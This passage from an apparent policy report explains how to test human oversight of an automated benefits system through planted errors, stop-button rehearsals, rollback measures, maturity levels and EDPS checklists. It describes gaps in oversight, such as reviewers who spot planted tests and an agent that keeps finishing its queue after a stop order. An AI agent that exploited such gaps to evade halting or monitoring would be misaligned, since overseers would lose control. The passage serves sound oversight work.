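Planting errors in a live service is also risky. If the inspector altered a real claimant's file and the reviewer missed it, the claimant could lose her income. The planted cases must therefore belong to fictional people, and the agency must catch them before they reach the payment system. Such tests are easier in airport screening, where no passenger needs to carry a test item. EDPS describes software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they noticed. In the benefits agency, reviewing 100 fictional claims would take two hours of the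 reviewer's week, so real claimants would wait longer for decisions. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only if this doesn't harm reviewers' performance or affect individuals.

Reviewers may also recognise planted cases, since a fictional claimant with no old letters or phone notes is easy to spot. They could then learn to catch fakes while missing real errors. The inspector can check for this by asking reviewers afterwards to guess which cases were planted. Copies of old cases that claimants won on appeal look more natural, although they represent only the people who appealed.

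Telling staff that tests happen, without saying when, seems fairer than secrecy and may keep them alert. But the result then reflects how staff perform when they expect tests, so the hit rate may fall once the inspector leaves. It may also fall because real errors are rarer than the 5% in this example, and people tend to overlook what they seldom see. Ghanem's concern about AI checkers applies here too, since a reviewer who catches the inspector's errors may still miss the software's. Planted errors should therefore resemble the system's own mistakes as closely as possible.

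### Stopping and undoing

A stop button needs a different test. According to Manheim and Homewood, the basic failure is that harm occurs before people can understand what is happening and react. The inspector therefore has to measure how long people take to do this, as well as how quickly the button works.

Suppose an agent at the benefits agency updates 12 payment records a minute, and each change triggers a letter that goes to a printing company 15 minutes later. In a rehearsal on an isolated copy of the system, the inspector introduces a faulty rule at 10:00. Staff notice at 10:14. The only person allowed to stop the agent is in a meeting and gives the order at 10:20. The agent then accepts no new work but finishes its queue, so the last record changes at 10:23, and the letters do not stop until then.

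The agent halted three minutes after the order to stop, but 23 minutes after the fault began. By then it had changed 276 records, and 96 letters had left for the printer. A faster stop button would have made little difference, because 20 of the 23 minutes passed before anyone used it. Letting the staff who noticed the fault stop the agent themselves would have halted it six minutes sooner and kept 72 of those letters from going to the printer. The EDPS checklist recommends giving staff this "stop-the-line" authority, protecting them from reprisals, and measuring reaction times.

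The inspector should then have the agency undo the damage, and record three results:

1. **Time to restore.** The agency restores the database from its 10:00 copy by 11:30, so the fault lasted an hour and a half.
2. **Work lost.** Restoring the copy also erases 90 correct changes that other staff made that morning. At four minutes each, re-entering them takes six hours.
3. **Effects left over.** All 276 records are right again, but the agency can't recall the 96 letters, and their recipients would believe that they had lost their benefits.

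A report that contained only "rollback successful" would omit the lost work and the letters. The lost work also matters for the next emergency, because staff who know that a stop loses six hours of work may hesitate to order one. The agency could fix the letter problem simply by holding each letter for 30 minutes. With that delay, none would have gone out before the agent halted.

Rehearsals on a copy can miss connections that exist only in the live system, such as another company's queue. A short live drill, run at a quiet hour with harmless records, would reveal some of them. The same timings would help show whether a developer could obey a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act.

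### Control spread over many people

In a large organisation, the person who could stop the system often isn't the one who notices the problem. Each week, a reviewer at the benefits agency might see one odd suspension of a claimant who has moved twice. Only a statistician who compares all the cases would see the pattern, and only the director can order a change to the software. An inspector who interviewed them separately would find that none has adequate control alone, but wouldn't learn whether they have it together.

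Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for a risk if each has the necessary power, knowledge and self-control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person to both understand the system and accept responsibility for it. An inspector can test whether someone in the organisation meets this second requirement in time. She could feed the rehearsal copy a growing number of wrongful suspensions, none suspicious by itself, and measure how long it takes someone with the authority to change the software to learn why they are happening.

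Suppliers also affect how much control an operator has. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare an operator with a pilot, who must check before a flight that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. Designers then have a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult. If a supplier won't let the agency test how a change of address affects the score, the inspector should record that as a gap in control.

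Two reviewers are less than twice as effective as one. If each independently catches 30% of errors and either can override, they catch 51% between them. They also wrongly override about 75 of the 1,900 cases without errors, compared with 38 for one reviewer. The EDPS describes a parallel version of this "four-eyes principle" in which neither reviewer knows the other's judgement. This prevents one from copying the other, but it can't correct a score that misleads them both.

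### Maturity levels, checklists and standards

Manheim and Homewood adapt one part of a Microsoft model into five levels of maturity for grading a whole organisation. At level 1, a team hasn't defined its risks, and any controls it has are "safety-washing" that gives false assurance. At level 2, it publicises safeguards that don't address key risks. At level 3, it correctly matches risks to safeguards in public documents but doesn't monitor all the important ones. At level 4, the safeguards are appropriate, but they cover only some stages of the system's life or lack continuous monitoring and planned reviews. At level 5, the team covers all appropriate risks, including those disclosed for similar systems, documents this publicly before any use, even internal, and prepares for risks it hasn't foreseen.

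The benefits agency would probably be at level 2, since it advertises human review but has no safeguard against the problem with addresses. The model is useful for such broad judgements, but it depends heavily on public documentation, so an agency with excellent but confidential controls against fraud would score badly. None of the five descriptions mentions a minimum detection rate.

Manheim and Homewood also suggest a simple figure for cases where no better measurement exists:

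**coverage × detection × remediation**

The reviewer sees every recommendation, so coverage is 100%. She detects 30% of the errors. If three quarters of her overrides reach the payment system before the nightly run, her review prevents about 22.5% of the wrongful suspensions. Moving the four o'clock deadline could raise that to 30%, even if she detects no more errors. The formula does not count false alarms, so the inspector should report those alongside the result.

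The two EDPS documents deal more directly with the daily work of review. The 2025 paper restates the four conditions, with "agency" in place of self-control, and lists what auditors should examine: how much staff depend on the system, when they see its output, whether the interface gives them a fair chance to intervene, and whether managers welcome disagreement. It also proposes that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and supervise it accordingly. The 2026 checklist turns much of this into items to tick, including a maximum workload per shift. But an organisation can tick "workload quota" even if it sets the quota at 400 per shift, and the EDPS says the checklist isn't a formal test of compliance. Apart from appeals, the checklist has no item on undoing what a system has already done.

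Technical standards could eventually settle some of the questions about how to measure human control. According to Manheim and Homewood, legislators left the definition of meaningful oversight to ISO, the international standards body, and its European counterparts CEN and CENELEC. Under ISO 37000, a standard on governing organisations, overseers should already understand enough for their oversight to be meaningful, and Manheim and Homewood apply the same principle to AI. But the European bodies have so far published only the quality management standard, so providers don't yet have an official European method for showing that a person can oversee their system.

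A standard could require organisations to run these tests and publish the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the time to halt and the effects they couldn't undo. It wouldn't need to set one pass mark for every job, because a 30% hit rate may be tolerable for a second check on office supplies but unacceptable for benefit suspensions. The EDPS paper describes a similar proposal by the legal scholar Laux that institutions share the results of empirical tests of their human oversight.
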